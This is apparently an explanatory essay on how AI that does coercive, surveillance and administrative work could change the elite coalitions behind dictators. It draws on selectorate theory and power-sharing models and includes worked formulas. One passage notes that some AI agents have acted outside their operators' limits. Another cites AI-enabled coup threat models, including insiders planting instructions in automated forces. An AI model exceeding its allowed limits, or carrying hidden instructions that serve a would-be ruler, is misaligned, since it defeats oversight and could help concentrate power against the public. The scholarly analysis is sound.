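# How AI-Enabled Control Could Change the Elite Coalitions That Keep Dictators in Power

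## Why dictators need other people, and what AI might replace

A dictatorship is a government whose leaders do not have to win free elections to stay in power. No dictator runs a country alone. Soldiers and police put down protests, party officials organise support, civil servants collect taxes, and business owners produce much of what the state taxes. Any of these groups can do its work badly, stop doing it, or help somebody else take over. Scholars of authoritarian politics have done a good deal of research on why these groups usually stay loyal, and what has changed when they do not.

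Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over part of the work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that dictators now rely on supporters who administer the state and hold off popular uprisings, but who can also abandon or overthrow them. They argue that if AI systems that obeyed the dictator performed those functions, the supporters would lose that power, and an army of drones and robots could put down any revolt by everybody else. The research organisation Forethought makes a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

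The counterclaim is that the ruler would still depend on people, though different ones, because somebody has to build an automated army, update it and guard access to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this, acknowledging that people at the companies that build such a force, or insiders who plant instructions in it, could turn it to their own ends.

Rulers already trade one dependence for another without AI. In August 2026, young soldiers mutinied in Niamey, Niger's capital, against General Abdourahamane Tchiani's junta. Analysts and diplomats told AP (2026) that the presidential guard secured the palace and that Russia's Africa Corps supported loyal troops from the air and on the ground. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes a country with two armies: the guard, which Tchiani commanded for twelve years and which gets the best equipment, and everyone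 else. Tchiani could survive the anger of his frontline soldiers because he had the guard and Moscow, and he now needs both.

### The ruler's two problems

The ruler is the person who heads an authoritarian regime, whatever their title. The elites are the military, party, administrative and business insiders whose cooperation the regime uses. The ruling coalition is the ruler and those elites whose support keeps the regime in power. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), modelled the term "ruling coalition" on the Soviet term "ruling group", which referred to Stalin's inner circle.

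Svolik's opening example is Syria. Bashar al-Asad, an eye doctor, had no political career until his older brother died in a car accident in 1994. When he became president in July 2000, he did not have enough power of his own to govern. His father had spent his last years building a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and ruling Baath Party officials to support his son.

In Svolik's account, a dictator faces two problems. The first is authoritarian control, the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude from power. The second is authoritarian power-sharing, the conflict between the dictator and his own allies. The first problem leads to the second because a dictator who cannot hold down the population alone takes on generals and party bosses, who are then close enough to remove him.

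Svolik argues that the second problem is so hard to solve because no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, and because violence is always available as a last resort in a dispute. The allies' only effective protection against a ruler who takes more than his agreed share is therefore the threat to replace him.

The usual remedies for the two problems also conflict. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater danger and concentrate power when insiders are. A ruler who fears both has no obvious reform to choose. AI may appeal to such a ruler partly because it could help against both threats.

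### How rulers and regimes fall

Most dictators who lose office against their will lose it to insiders. Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it. Regime insiders removed 205, a little over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his coups include both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah in 1966.

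Svolik's two-thirds figure is a share of forced exits only. He leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, which makes a large difference. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites two earlier findings. Coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits (about 66%) in one dataset, but only about a third of all exits from office in autocracies in another. Svolik's calculation entirely excludes Stalin, who died of a stroke after making himself untouchable.

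There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the uprisings were failures of the coalition too. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania called a rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest. When the crowd demanded that he step down, he ordered the security forces to disperse it. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days the new authorities had arrested him. The army's refusal decided the outcome, although Svolik treats this as the model case of a ruler falling to the masses.

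Counting regimes gives a different result. A regime is the group in power and the rules by which it chooses leaders, and it can outlast several rulers. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified every autocratic regime that fell between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and recorded how each one fell. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extended the data to 2017. Of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ousted roughly a third and protests 16%. Of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ousted about 9% and protests 23%.

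The later percentages rest on few cases. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article by the same three scholars, reports that 44 regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, ten of them to protests. Nine per cent is therefore about four regimes. The article also reports that 19 regimes lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests, whereas the working paper puts elections level with protests. The ranking of elections and protests is therefore less certain than the decline of coups.

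The two counts differ so much partly because they cover different years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, report that the share of leaders ousted by coup also fell after the Cold War, when military regimes shrank from 38% of all autocracies to under a tenth. The larger reason is that insiders can replace the ruler and keep the regime. Svolik counts Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of his predecessor in Tunisia in 1987 as a coup, while Frantz and colleagues date a single Tunisian regime from 1956 until protesters brought it down in 2011. Regime counts therefore measure the danger to the whole coalition rather than to the ruler alone. The claim that AI could free rulers from their supporters is mainly about the danger to the ruler, which leader counts measure.

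Both series end before the recent return of coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. In Africa, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successful military takeovers from 2020 to December 2025; the latest event it covers is a failed attempt in Benin. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) counted ten because it left out Chad, where a military council took over in 2021 after the president's death.

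Powell and Thyne keep a running dataset in which a coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They tentatively added the Niger mutiny of 29 August 2026 as another coup attempt. So the 9% figure is a poor guide to the 2020s.

Not all of these cases involved the fall of a dictator. The 2023 coup that brought Tchiani to power in Niger removed an elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, whose guard Tchiani commanded (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). The coup in Gabon that year did end 55 years of rule by one family. Madagascar is harder to classify, because an elite army unit ousted the president in October 2025 after weeks of protest by young people.

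### What each group supplies and can withhold

The exit data show that insiders are dangerous to dictators, but not why dictators need them. The reasons differ from group to group, as do the ways insiders can defect, or withdraw their support.

| Group | What it supplies | What it gets in return | How it can withhold its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and police | Force against crowds, rivals and foreign enemies; protection of the ruler | Pay, equipment, promotion, a share of state business | Refuse to fire, stay in barracks, mutiny, join a coup |
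| Ruling party | Candidates for office, organised support, a place where insiders can bargain | Posts, careers, a say in the succession | Vote the leader out, back a rival, stop turning out supporters |
| Civil service | Taxes, records, services, the execution of orders | Salaries, secure jobs, chances for private gain | Delay, misreport, enforce selectively, strike |
| Business | Revenue, jobs, foreign currency, technology | Contracts, licences, protection from competitors | Stop investing, move money abroad, pay for the opposition |

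The party's role is the least obvious, since it commands no troops and earns no revenue. Magaloni's *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* starts with the problem that a dictator cannot easily commit himself to treating loyal friends well. If they do not believe his promises, they have reason to plot against him, and he is in permanent danger. Parties and elections can make those promises more credible, which reassures his friends and makes him safer from plots.

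Many of the people in the table can withhold their support quietly, in the ways the last column lists. A tax inspector can overlook unpaid taxes without anyone's help, and a factory owner can decide not to build another factory. A coup, by contrast, needs a conspiracy. It is the army's most dangerous weapon against the ruler and also the riskiest to use; after the mutiny, Niger's state television paraded dozens of young soldiers. Officers and party officials also depend on the ruler, because they could easily lose their posts under a new one, who would have his own friends to reward.

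### What AI would have to do

AI-enabled control is the use of AI to do coercive, surveillance, administrative or economic work that a regime otherwise needs people to do. Software that reads private messages counts because informers and censors used to do that job. Switching off the internet during a protest is also digital repression, but it replaces hardly anyone.

Surveillance is the clearest example of how technology can reduce the number of people a dictator needs. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million, and estimates of its informants range from 500,000 to two million. The article in Foreign Affairs points out that programs don't have to be paid to read messages or follow people's movements. Frantz and colleagues add that a regime can buy the technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use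 it, often with Chinese help. The regime then has to keep the loyalty of those officials and the supplier, instead of winning the loyalty of thousands of agents.

So far, dictatorships seem to have added digital repression to older methods, which still take guards and interrogators. Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from six measures, including social media monitoring and internet filtering, and compared each dictatorship with itself over time up to 2017. More digital repression went with a lower risk of protest, but also with more torture and imprisonment. Regimes that used more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xu Xu (2020), as summarised in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, finds that digital surveillance allows more targeted repression and so lowers the cost of buying support. All of this is early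 evidence about AI itself, since shutdowns and simple filters make up much of the index.

As of October 2026, AI systems are much closer to doing some of the jobs in the table than others. They are strongest at work with text, images and data, and can filter posts, match faces and search tax or bank records at a scale that no human staff could manage. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, can also do hours of software, research or office work while people set the goals and check the results. They are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised, and some have acted outside the limits their operators set, which would be a serious defect in a system meant to replace disloyal guards. AI is less capable at physical work. Forethought's scenarios include robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, but in its April 2025 report it judged that the scenarios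 required capabilities far beyond those available at the time. Software has improved a great deal since then, but an army or a ministry without people is still a projection.

Much therefore depends on how large a role AI plays in the relationship between the ruler and the elites. In its smallest role, AI assists insiders. A censor with a good filter covers more messages, and a tax office finds more evasion. The regime may need fewer officials, but each one who remains then handles more of the state's work, so a refusal by one of them could harm the ruler more than before.

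Rulers can also use AI to watch insiders. Frantz and colleagues cite research on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, where the authorities often leave posts about local corruption uncensored to help them monitor local officials. Such surveillance makes it riskier to steal or plot, but it does not replace the people being watched. A general under constant surveillance still commands the division that the ruler needs, and someone still has to operate the system and decide what information reaches the ruler.

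Insiders' threat to walk out loses its force only when AI replaces them, because the work then continues without them. The effect also depends on which insiders AI replaces. Automated infantry would remove the kind of soldier who mutinied in Niamey, and would leave a disloyal general with no troops to bring over, unless the machines followed his orders. Automating planning and logistics while keeping human infantry would weaken the general staff but leave in place the soldiers who could mutiny.

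## How rewards and replaceability buy loyalty

A general who could overthrow the ruler will usually leave him alone if he expects to be worse off afterwards. Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out how much a ruler must spend on his insiders so that they expect to lose by overthrowing him. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow presented it in an article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and then at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003, reissued in 2005).

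The theory describes every government by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is the pool from which a ruler can draw essential supporters, and the winning coalition (W) is the part of that pool whose support he must keep. The selectorate may be the party's members in a one-party state, or a handful of senior officers in a military junta. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson 2013) lists the usual requirements for joining the selectorate as ancestry, wealth, gender, age, and special skill or knowledge. Of these, AI is most likely to change the skill requirement.

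W is much smaller than the number of people who work for the state. A hundred thousand conscripts who obey whichever general commands them add nothing to W, although the general may count toward it. So a ruler could automate many state jobs and still need the same number of essential supporters.

### Why a small coalition gets private rewards

Rulers can win support by providing public or private goods. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everybody in the country. Private goods, such as monopolies, bribes and access to scarce foreign currency, go only to the people the ruler picks.

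In an example from the 2002 article, a leader can spend $1,000 on private goods for her supporters or on a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 in private goods, which they will prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, so they would rather have the public good. Their preference switches at fifty supporters, where an equal share of the money is also worth $20.

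Most real policies mix the two. The article cites Robert Bates's work on African agriculture, which describes government boards that bought farmers' entire crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. To keep farmers producing, the governments handed out cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help.

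If AI did reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, the theory would therefore predict more spending on cronies and less on everyone else. That spending alone does not explain why the cronies stay loyal, because a rival could promise them the same money or more.

### Why replaceable insiders stay loyal

Insiders cannot rely on a rival's promises, because once in power he will have his own friends to reward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this by assuming that each member of the selectorate has some "affinity" with each leader, such as friendship or a shared ideology. The present ruler has already shown whom he favours by choosing his coalition, but nobody knows whom the challenger favours until he takes office. An insider who helps the challenger therefore has only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. The lower W/S is, the more an insider risks by defecting, and the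 less the ruler has to pay to keep him loyal.

A simplified version of the model shows how much less. It leaves out public goods and taxes, treats twice the money as twice as good, and assumes the coup succeeds and the current ruler never drops a loyal insider. Suppose the state has a budget of R each period and the ruler pays each insider g. The discount factor d measures how much insiders care about the future. If d is 0.9, a payment due next period is worth nine-tenths as much to them as the same payment today.

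An insider who stays loyal receives g in every period. The whole stream is worth:

g / (1 − d)

A challenger can offer the entire budget for one period, which gives each of his W supporters R/W. After that he is an ordinary ruler and pays his insiders g, as his predecessor did. The defector is one of those insiders with probability W/S, so defecting is worth:

R/W + (W/S) × g × d / (1 − d)

The ruler is safe if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Setting them equal and multiplying each insider's pay by W gives the least he must spend on all of them together:

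Total payment = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

The leader keeps the rest. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) restates the full model from the 2003 book, which also includes public goods, taxes and diminishing returns. W/S and d enter the full model's loyalty condition in the same way.

With a budget of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the simplified condition gives these results:

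| Supporters needed (W) | Pool (S) | Chance of a place after a coup | Ruler's total payment | Pay per insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | about 11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | about 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 12 | 83% | 40 | 4 |

In this version, a smaller coalition mostly benefits the insiders who remain. Cutting the coalition from a hundred people to ten saves the ruler less than one unit out of a hundred, while each remaining insider gets about nine times more. This is because a challenger also has fewer people to pay and can promise each of them 10 units instead of 1.

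The pool makes a much larger difference to the ruler. Ten officers in a junta of twelve have little to fear from a coup, since most of them would keep their places. To keep them loyal, the ruler must pay each officer 4 in every period, worth 40 in all. An officer who defected would get 10 at once, plus an 83% chance of 4 in each later period, worth another 30. If every member of the pool were essential, the ruler would have to hand over the whole budget.

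Insiders cost more to keep loyal when they are less patient. If d were 0.5 instead of 0.9, ten insiders from a pool of a thousand would cost about 50. Insiders who doubt that the ruler will be around to pay them behave much like impatient ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Robert Mugabe, who kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed. In their account, the coalition turned on him because his health was failing and its members feared that his wife would succeed him.

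### When AI would raise or lower the price

The formula suggests that AI would help a ruler most where his supporters are now hard to replace. Widening the pool from 12 people to 1,000 cuts the cost of keeping ten insiders loyal from 40 to about 10.1, but widening it from 1,000 to a million saves less than 0.1. So a system that let any competent officer do the work of a rare specialist could save the ruler a great deal in bribes, while one that made it even easier to replace policemen would save almost nothing in bribes, though it might save on wages.

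AI could also make a ruler's position worse. Suppose he needs a hundred supporters out of a thousand, automates most of what they do, and then needs ten of the only twelve people who can run the machines. His total payment rises from about 11 to 40, and each insider gets about 36 times as much as before. Scarce AI engineers are the obvious candidates, but they would fit the model only if they could help a rival take power, for example by handing him control of the system. An engineer who could only resign would have some bargaining power, but of a different kind.

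W/S is the chance of getting a place only if everyone in the pool is equally likely to get one. A general who brings a division to the coup probably has better odds, since the new ruler will need his troops for a while. The current ruler must therefore give him large rewards to keep him loyal, even if a thousand other officers are qualified for his job. Automating his division would reduce the rewards needed, provided the machines did not follow his orders.

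### When insiders also fear the present ruler

Many dictators dismiss or kill loyal insiders. Zeilberger cites Stalin and Mao, as well as Saddam Hussein, who killed nearly all of his closest supporters, and Kim Jong-un, who executed relatives and party officials. She extends the theory by asking how much a ruler must give insiders to keep them loyal when they are unsure of their places under that ruler as well as under a challenger.

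She compares two extreme cases. In the original model, insiders are certain to keep their places if the ruler survives. In her alternative, they are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under the challenger, so they compare only what each man offers now. Since the challenger will offer everything, the ruler must do the same. In the simplified condition, the cost of keeping ten insiders loyal, drawn from a pool of a thousand, rises from about 10.1 to 100.

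Her worked example uses the full model, with a selectorate of 10,000 and a coalition of 300. When insiders are sure of their places, the ruler gives each of them about 43 units of private goods, provides 352 units of public goods, and keeps 20,780 for himself, about a fifth of all revenue. When they are equally unsure, each gets about 52 units, public goods rise to 602, and the ruler keeps nothing. The difference shrinks as the coalition grows, so it matters mainly in autocracies. (Reproducing these figures requires a discount factor of 0.5 and a tax rate of 0.55, because the paper swaps the two values.)

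Zeilberger acknowledges that neither extreme is realistic. Insiders always know something about a ruler who has been in office for a while, but they can never be completely sure of him. In an intermediate case, where each of the ten insiders expects only an even chance of keeping his place in any later period, the simplified condition requires the ruler to pay about 18.5 instead of 10.1, a large increase but still far less than the whole budget.

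The extension implies that insiders who survive a purge can gain from it, because the ruler has to pay them more now when their future is less certain. Zeilberger suggests that this may be why insiders let a ruler purge their colleagues, and that they may even have reason to make their own ranks less stable if they expect to survive.

The extension implies that frequent purges make a ruler easier to remove in a coup, because he has less money left for emergencies. But leniency is also risky, since a challenger who does not fear punishment may be more willing to attempt a coup. The balance of fear can also change quickly. Within a month in early 2011, Hosni Mubarak's supporters in Egypt went from relying on him for their future to doubting that he would stay in power.

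Zeilberger does not test the model on data, and some of the cases she mentions fit it badly. The model predicts that rulers with frightened insiders will provide more public goods, including political freedoms, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of Stalin or Idi Amin. One of several possible explanations she offers is that purges may also have weakened potential challengers, so insiders still had more to fear from a change of ruler than from the ruler they had.

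The extension exposes a weakness in the argument that AI makes rulers safer by making supporters replaceable. Replaceable supporters accept smaller rewards for their loyalty only while they expect a rival who took power to replace them and the current ruler to keep them. An official who has watched the ruler automate his colleagues' jobs may reasonably conclude that his own is next, and he will then demand larger rewards for as long as the ruler still needs him.

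### The dispute over the evidence

The 2003 book tested the theory on data from many countries and reported strong support. Clarke and Stone (2008) argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that much of this support came from a statistical mistake.

The book estimates W and S from widely used ratings of political institutions, including some used to score democracy. W takes only five possible values and S only three, and the book itself calls the measures crude. W is also highly correlated with democracy, at about 0.8. So if people live longer in countries with large coalitions, an analyst has to find out whether the coalition or some other feature of democracy is the cause.

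The usual method is to put W and democracy into the same regression. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead replaced democracy with the part of it that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone show that this attributes to W any explanatory power it shares with democracy, and that the estimate for W is exactly what it would be if democracy were left out.

Clarke and Stone then re-ran the tests with democracy properly included. Of the book's 70 estimates for W and W/S, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, by the book's estimate, the largest coalitions raised life expectancy by nearly 13.5 years compared with the smallest. Clarke and Stone judged that figure to be more than four times too high.

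In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion drawn from it. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy without using the disputed method. W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of them. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the new tests did not solve the problem of measuring W and S.

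This exchange is of limited use for the question of AI and loyalty because it is mostly about whether large coalitions get more public goods, whereas the argument about replaceability depends on W/S. Clarke and Stone report that W and W/S were correlated at 0.99 in the book's data, so the two are practically the same variable, and the data cannot show whether insiders are loyal because they are few and well paid or because they are easy to replace. The claim that replaceable insiders cost less to keep loyal therefore rests mainly on the logic of the model.

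*A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) presents a later measure by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. It averages four ratings from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country's institutions, and it takes thousands of values instead of five. The ratings cover the independence of the election authority, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether succession is hereditary or confined to the military or a single party. The new measure is better for comparing dictatorships with democracies, but it would hardly change if a dictator depended on ten generals instead of a hundred, including if he had replaced the other ninety with software.

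### Supporters who differ and coalitions that change

The basic model assumes that all supporters want the same things and count equally. Gallagher and Hanson object that this leaves out who the supporters are, which may matter as much as how many there are. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, China and Vietnam, where narrow elites governed while the economy grew rapidly. On their reading, selectorate theory predicts that communist states will look like North Korea, with a small, well-rewarded elite and a neglected population. They argue that some small coalitions want growth, or want things that happen to produce it.

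Their objection applies to AI. If a ruler replaces ten generals with ten engineers, the coalition size W is still ten, so the model predicts no change. But the engineers could not storm the palace as the generals could, though they might be able to disable the army by computer.

Gallagher and Hanson also criticise the theory for grouping schools and roads with free speech and a free press as public goods, and for letting the ruler choose only the total. A ruler who provides more of one must then provide more of the other, so the model rules out the combination of economic growth and harsh repression that China's leaders have managed for decades. Their later review article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, adds that the selectorate is a doubtful idea where no working institution governs the transfer of power, and concludes that the theory is a "blunt instrument" for understanding dictatorships.

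The original model is also criticised for treating W and S as fixed, although rulers plainly try to change them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's later model addresses this by letting the ruler adjust W to whichever threat he fears more. Insiders in a mid-sized coalition may support either a purge or a liberalisation, as long as they keep their own places, because either can raise their payoff. In the simplified condition, with a pool of 1,000, an insider's payoff falls from about 1 in a coalition of ten to a low of 0.036 in a coalition of about 556, then recovers to 0.1 if everyone is included. The full model has a similar dip.

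To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first estimated the risk of a coup and of a revolution in each country and year from factors such as the ruler's health, time in office, protests and economic growth. They then compared those risks with changes in W over the next few years, using about 7,300 observations from 162 countries. Coalitions tended to shrink when the estimated risk of a coup was higher and to grow when the estimated risk of revolution was higher. However, the first step is weak, explaining only about 3% of the variation in coups and 6% in revolutions. The two scholars say they would expect this, because rulers who see a threat coming act to prevent it. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to prove wrong, because poor predictions then count in its favour.

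Researchers have more recently tried to measure coalitions directly. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026) summarises research in which V-Dem's experts identified the groups whose support kept each regime in power between 1789 and 2020. Regimes with larger and more varied coalitions lasted longer. After accounting for coalition size, the predicted chance of collapse in a given year was about 10% for a regime that relied on one social group and under 4% for one that relied on ten or more. The pattern also held among autocracies alone.

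This does not necessarily contradict selectorate theory, which holds that rulers survive longest with small coalitions and large pools, because the new research follows regimes rather than individual rulers and counts broad social groups that have no direct part in government. Its results also differ by type of threat. Kiflemariam and Knutsen list vulnerability to coups among the dangers of a narrow coalition, but the estimates they present show that larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings and had no clear effect on coups. A ruler who used AI to manage with fewer supporters might therefore face a greater risk of uprisings, unless AI could also control the crowds. The data do not clearly show whether he would face more or fewer coups.

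## How the ruler and the elites hold each other in check

Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler must pay his insiders, but it mostly assumes that he will keep paying. No outside authority can force him to, because an authority with that power would also limit the power that he and his allies want to keep for themselves. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honor it after growing stronger.

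Power-sharing is an arrangement in which elites hold offices, forces or resources that the ruler cannot take back at will. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how such arrangements last and how they break down. The ruler has reason to take more than his share of power, for instance by giving his relatives command of the best regiments. The elites see only part of what he does, so they may overthrow a ruler who has kept to the arrangement or fail to notice that a ruler is breaking it.

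Elites may also let a ruler's small power grabs pass, because a coup is dangerous for anyone who attempts it. If several insiders are strong enough to resist, each may wait for another to take the risk. A ruler who gets away with enough small gains can become too strong to remove.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the elites can still remove a ruler who goes too far, and established once they cannot. Personalisation is the shift of power from the ruling coalition to the ruler, and it leads to an established autocracy if nobody stops it. PRI (2022), in a report on research by Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert, points out that a dictator whom an elite can check may look from abroad just like one in full control.

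### When elites can credibly threaten to rebel

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009 working paper; 2013 journal article), Boix and Svolik show how the threat of rebellion weakens as the ruler grows stronger. In their model, power is divided between the ruler and many notables, each of whom matters locally but not nationally. A government needs the support of people who together hold some minimum share of the country's power.

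Suppose the minimum is 60% and the ruler holds 20% himself. He then needs allies who hold another 40%, and the remaining 40% belongs to people outside the coalition. A challenger who won over all the outsiders would still need 20% more, so he would have to attract half of the ruler's allies. In general, the fraction of the allies who must defect is:

(2 × minimum share − 1) / (minimum share − ruler's own share)

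| Ruler's own share of power | Share his allies must hold | Fraction of allies who must defect to remove him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

Boix and Svolik consider only rulers below the last row, but the same arithmetic applies beyond it. Once the ruler holds more than 40%, everybody else together holds less than 60%, so nobody can form a government without him. Yet he cannot govern alone until he holds 60% himself. Between 40% and 60%, his allies could halt the government by walking out, which gives them bargaining power, but they could not replace him. If AI gave a ruler more than 40% of his own, he could escape the threat of a coup long before he could govern without allies.

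Below that point, each ally has to guess what the others will do. Plotters have to communicate in secret, so each ally hears a slightly different version of the challenger's offer. An ally who is evenly torn between joining and not joining cannot tell whether the others have heard better or worse offers, and in the model she treats every level of participation as equally likely. If half the allies must join, she gives the rebellion an even chance of success. If two-thirds must join, she gives it one chance in three.

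Suppose the ruler pays an ally 1 and would impose a punishment worth 3 if she joined a rebellion that failed. If the rebellion has an even chance of success, loyalty is worth 0.5 to her, because she gets nothing if the ruler falls. Rebelling is worth the challenger's offer minus 1.5, so she joins only if she values the offer at more than 2. If the rebellion needs two-thirds of the allies to join, she must value the offer at more than about 2.67. The ruler can raise this threshold by paying more or punishing more harshly, so a ruler who can reliably identify and punish plotters can pay his allies less.

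Other scholars give more weight to shared expectations, arguing that allies desert a ruler when they come to believe that everyone else will. Boix and Svolik reply that the stakes are too high for allies to act on such beliefs alone, and that their choice depends on power and rewards. Their model produces this result by assuming that each ally has slightly inaccurate information about what the challenger is offering. If everyone knew the offer exactly, the model would often allow the allies either to desert or to stay loyal, depending only on what they expected of each other.

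### Why councils and regular meetings help

A ruler can also cheat by lying about how much money there is to share. If only he sees the accounts and he says there is none this year, his allies cannot tell a crisis from theft. They can punish him only by rebelling, so to deter theft they have to threaten rebellion whenever they go unpaid. An honest ruler can therefore lose power when a fall in export prices leaves him unable to pay them.

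Politburos, ruling councils and legislatures can reduce this danger. If the allies regularly review revenue and spending together, they can check whether the crisis is real and leave an honest ruler alone. They can also see when the ruler stops calling meetings or ignores the rules, which warns them that he may be about to cheat. Boix and Svolik simplify their model by assuming that a council reveals the finances completely.

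An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose a crisis occurs in four periods out of ten, and in a good period the ruler owes his allies 40% of the proceeds. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which he keeps the bargain. This time the discount factor measures how much the ruler cares about the future, so a lower minimum means that a less patient ruler will still share.

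| Chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds | Discount factor needed without a council | Discount factor needed with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In the top row, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.85 keeps the bargain with or without a council. Without one, however, he faces a 20% chance of being overthrown in every period even though he is honest, because his allies rebel in each crisis and succeed half the time. In the middle row, he keeps the bargain only if there is a council. In the bottom row, he cheats in either case, because his allies can detect his cheating but can do little about it.

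In the model, the ruler in the bottom row still runs a 10% risk of removal in every period, because his allies will abandon him as soon as a more attractive challenger appears. A ruler whom AI had made somewhat stronger could end up in the same position, where the risk of removal is too low to make him keep his promises but he is not powerful enough to survive breaking them indefinitely.

The table holds the allies' total share fixed. Boix and Svolik note that a stronger ruler also needs fewer allies, which reduces the total share needed to keep them and makes the ruler less tempted to cheat. The two effects work against each other, so an increase in the ruler's power need not make sharing harder.

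### The Politburo before, during and after Stalin's dominance

The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, is a clear example of a council that worked and then lost its function. From 1919 until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, its members discussed major decisions and generally followed its rules on membership, agenda and procedure. Those rules changed little after the purges, but Stalin made decisions with a "ruling group" of four to eight men he picked. He set the agenda, time and place of its meetings. The group often met late at night and kept no record of its decisions.

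Two later changes suggest that the balance of power determined how far Stalin's associates could check him. During the Second World War, they regained some independence because they had ministries and war production to run, but he attacked them personally after the war. Between 1950 and 1952, his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The others kept meeting without him, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, with fixed membership, agendas and committees. Boix and Svolik argue that these habits became the basis for the collective leadership that followed his death in 1953.

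This evidence comes from only one country, and Stalin's power is hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Still, many of the same men worked under much the same written rules throughout, so the rules alone cannot account for the changes.

Boix and Svolik also use statistics from many countries. They cannot observe the balance of power directly, so they use the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins, and find that both affected the existence of legislatures as they expected. They also find that dictators with such institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. The stand-ins are only indirect measures of who commands the troops, so this evidence is weaker than the Soviet case on why councils become empty, though it covers far more countries.

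Formal rules are generally a poor guide to how dictatorships change leaders. A review article by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) reports that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half of the changes involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

### Institutions that give rivals real power

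If councils work only when their members could remove the ruler, an institution that strengthens the members should constrain the ruler more than one that only informs them. The political scientist Anne Meng (2019) argues in *Accessing the state* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give elites real access to state power, such as important government posts. In her model, a leader decides at the start of their rule whether to accept binding constraints. If the leader accepts, the elites will later be strong enough to defend their share themselves, so they can trust the leader's promises.

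Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) opens with Tanzania and Guinea, which had similar formal institutions soon after independence, including a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. Meng counts four peaceful changes of leader in Tanzania under a single ruling party. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled until he died in 1984, and the army seized power within days.

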